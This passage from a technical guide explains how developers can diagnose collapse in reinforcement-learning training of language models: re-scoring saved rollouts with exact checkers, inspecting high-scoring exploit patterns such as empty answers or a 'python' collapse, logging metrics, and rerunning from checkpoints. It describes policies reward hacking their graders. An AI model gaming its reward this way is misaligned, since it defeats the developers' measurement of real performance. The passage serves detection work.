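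Next, the developer can re-score saved rollouts from early and late in training. Egashira and colleagues did this at every step with an exact checker. Random errors occur at a constant rate even as the policy changes, whereas a false-positive rate that climbs towards 100% suggests an exploit. Most tasks have no exact checker, so people or a stronger model would have to grade a sample. If 10% of wrong answers pass, a sample of 200 wrong answers estimates that rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large rise.

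Reading the highest-scoring responses can then show what the errors have in common, such as an empty answer or the same opening words. This is common practice, and it also explained the "python" collapse. A developer who finds a suspicious pattern can calculate C from the re-scored rollouts.

If the reward still looks sound, the next things to check are group variance, response length, entropy, the probability of correct responses and the agreement between sampler and trainer. A short average response may point to a length term, which can cause collapse by itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book-length guide, recommends logging the share of zero-variance groups from the start, but it gives no tested threshold. It also describes a 32-billion-parameter run that engineers prepared to stop because the logs looked so bad, though this was a false alarm. Some logged measures can also look normal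 while performance falls. In *Autorubric* (2026), the validation score fell from 0.795 to 0.629 while the KL divergence stayed bounded and the format stayed correct. Entropy did fall, but the logs couldn't rule out a badly specified reward.

The last step is to restart from a checkpoint saved before the decline and change one component at a time. Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison in separate training runs and found that removing clipping destabilised GRPO, while removing the correction for changed probabilities had little effect. The most direct test of the reward is to substitute a trusted scorer and leave the optimiser unchanged. Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker on only some steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to rescue most runs that had levelled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step, and the policy usually still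 produced the pattern.

A change that stops the collapse doesn't always reveal its cause, because a smaller learning rate or a stronger KL penalty can slow down reward hacking. A rerun may also be stable by chance. If a setup collapses in half of its runs, as it did with one of the judges, one rerun after a useless change has a 50% chance of being stable, while four reruns have about a 6% chance of all being stable.
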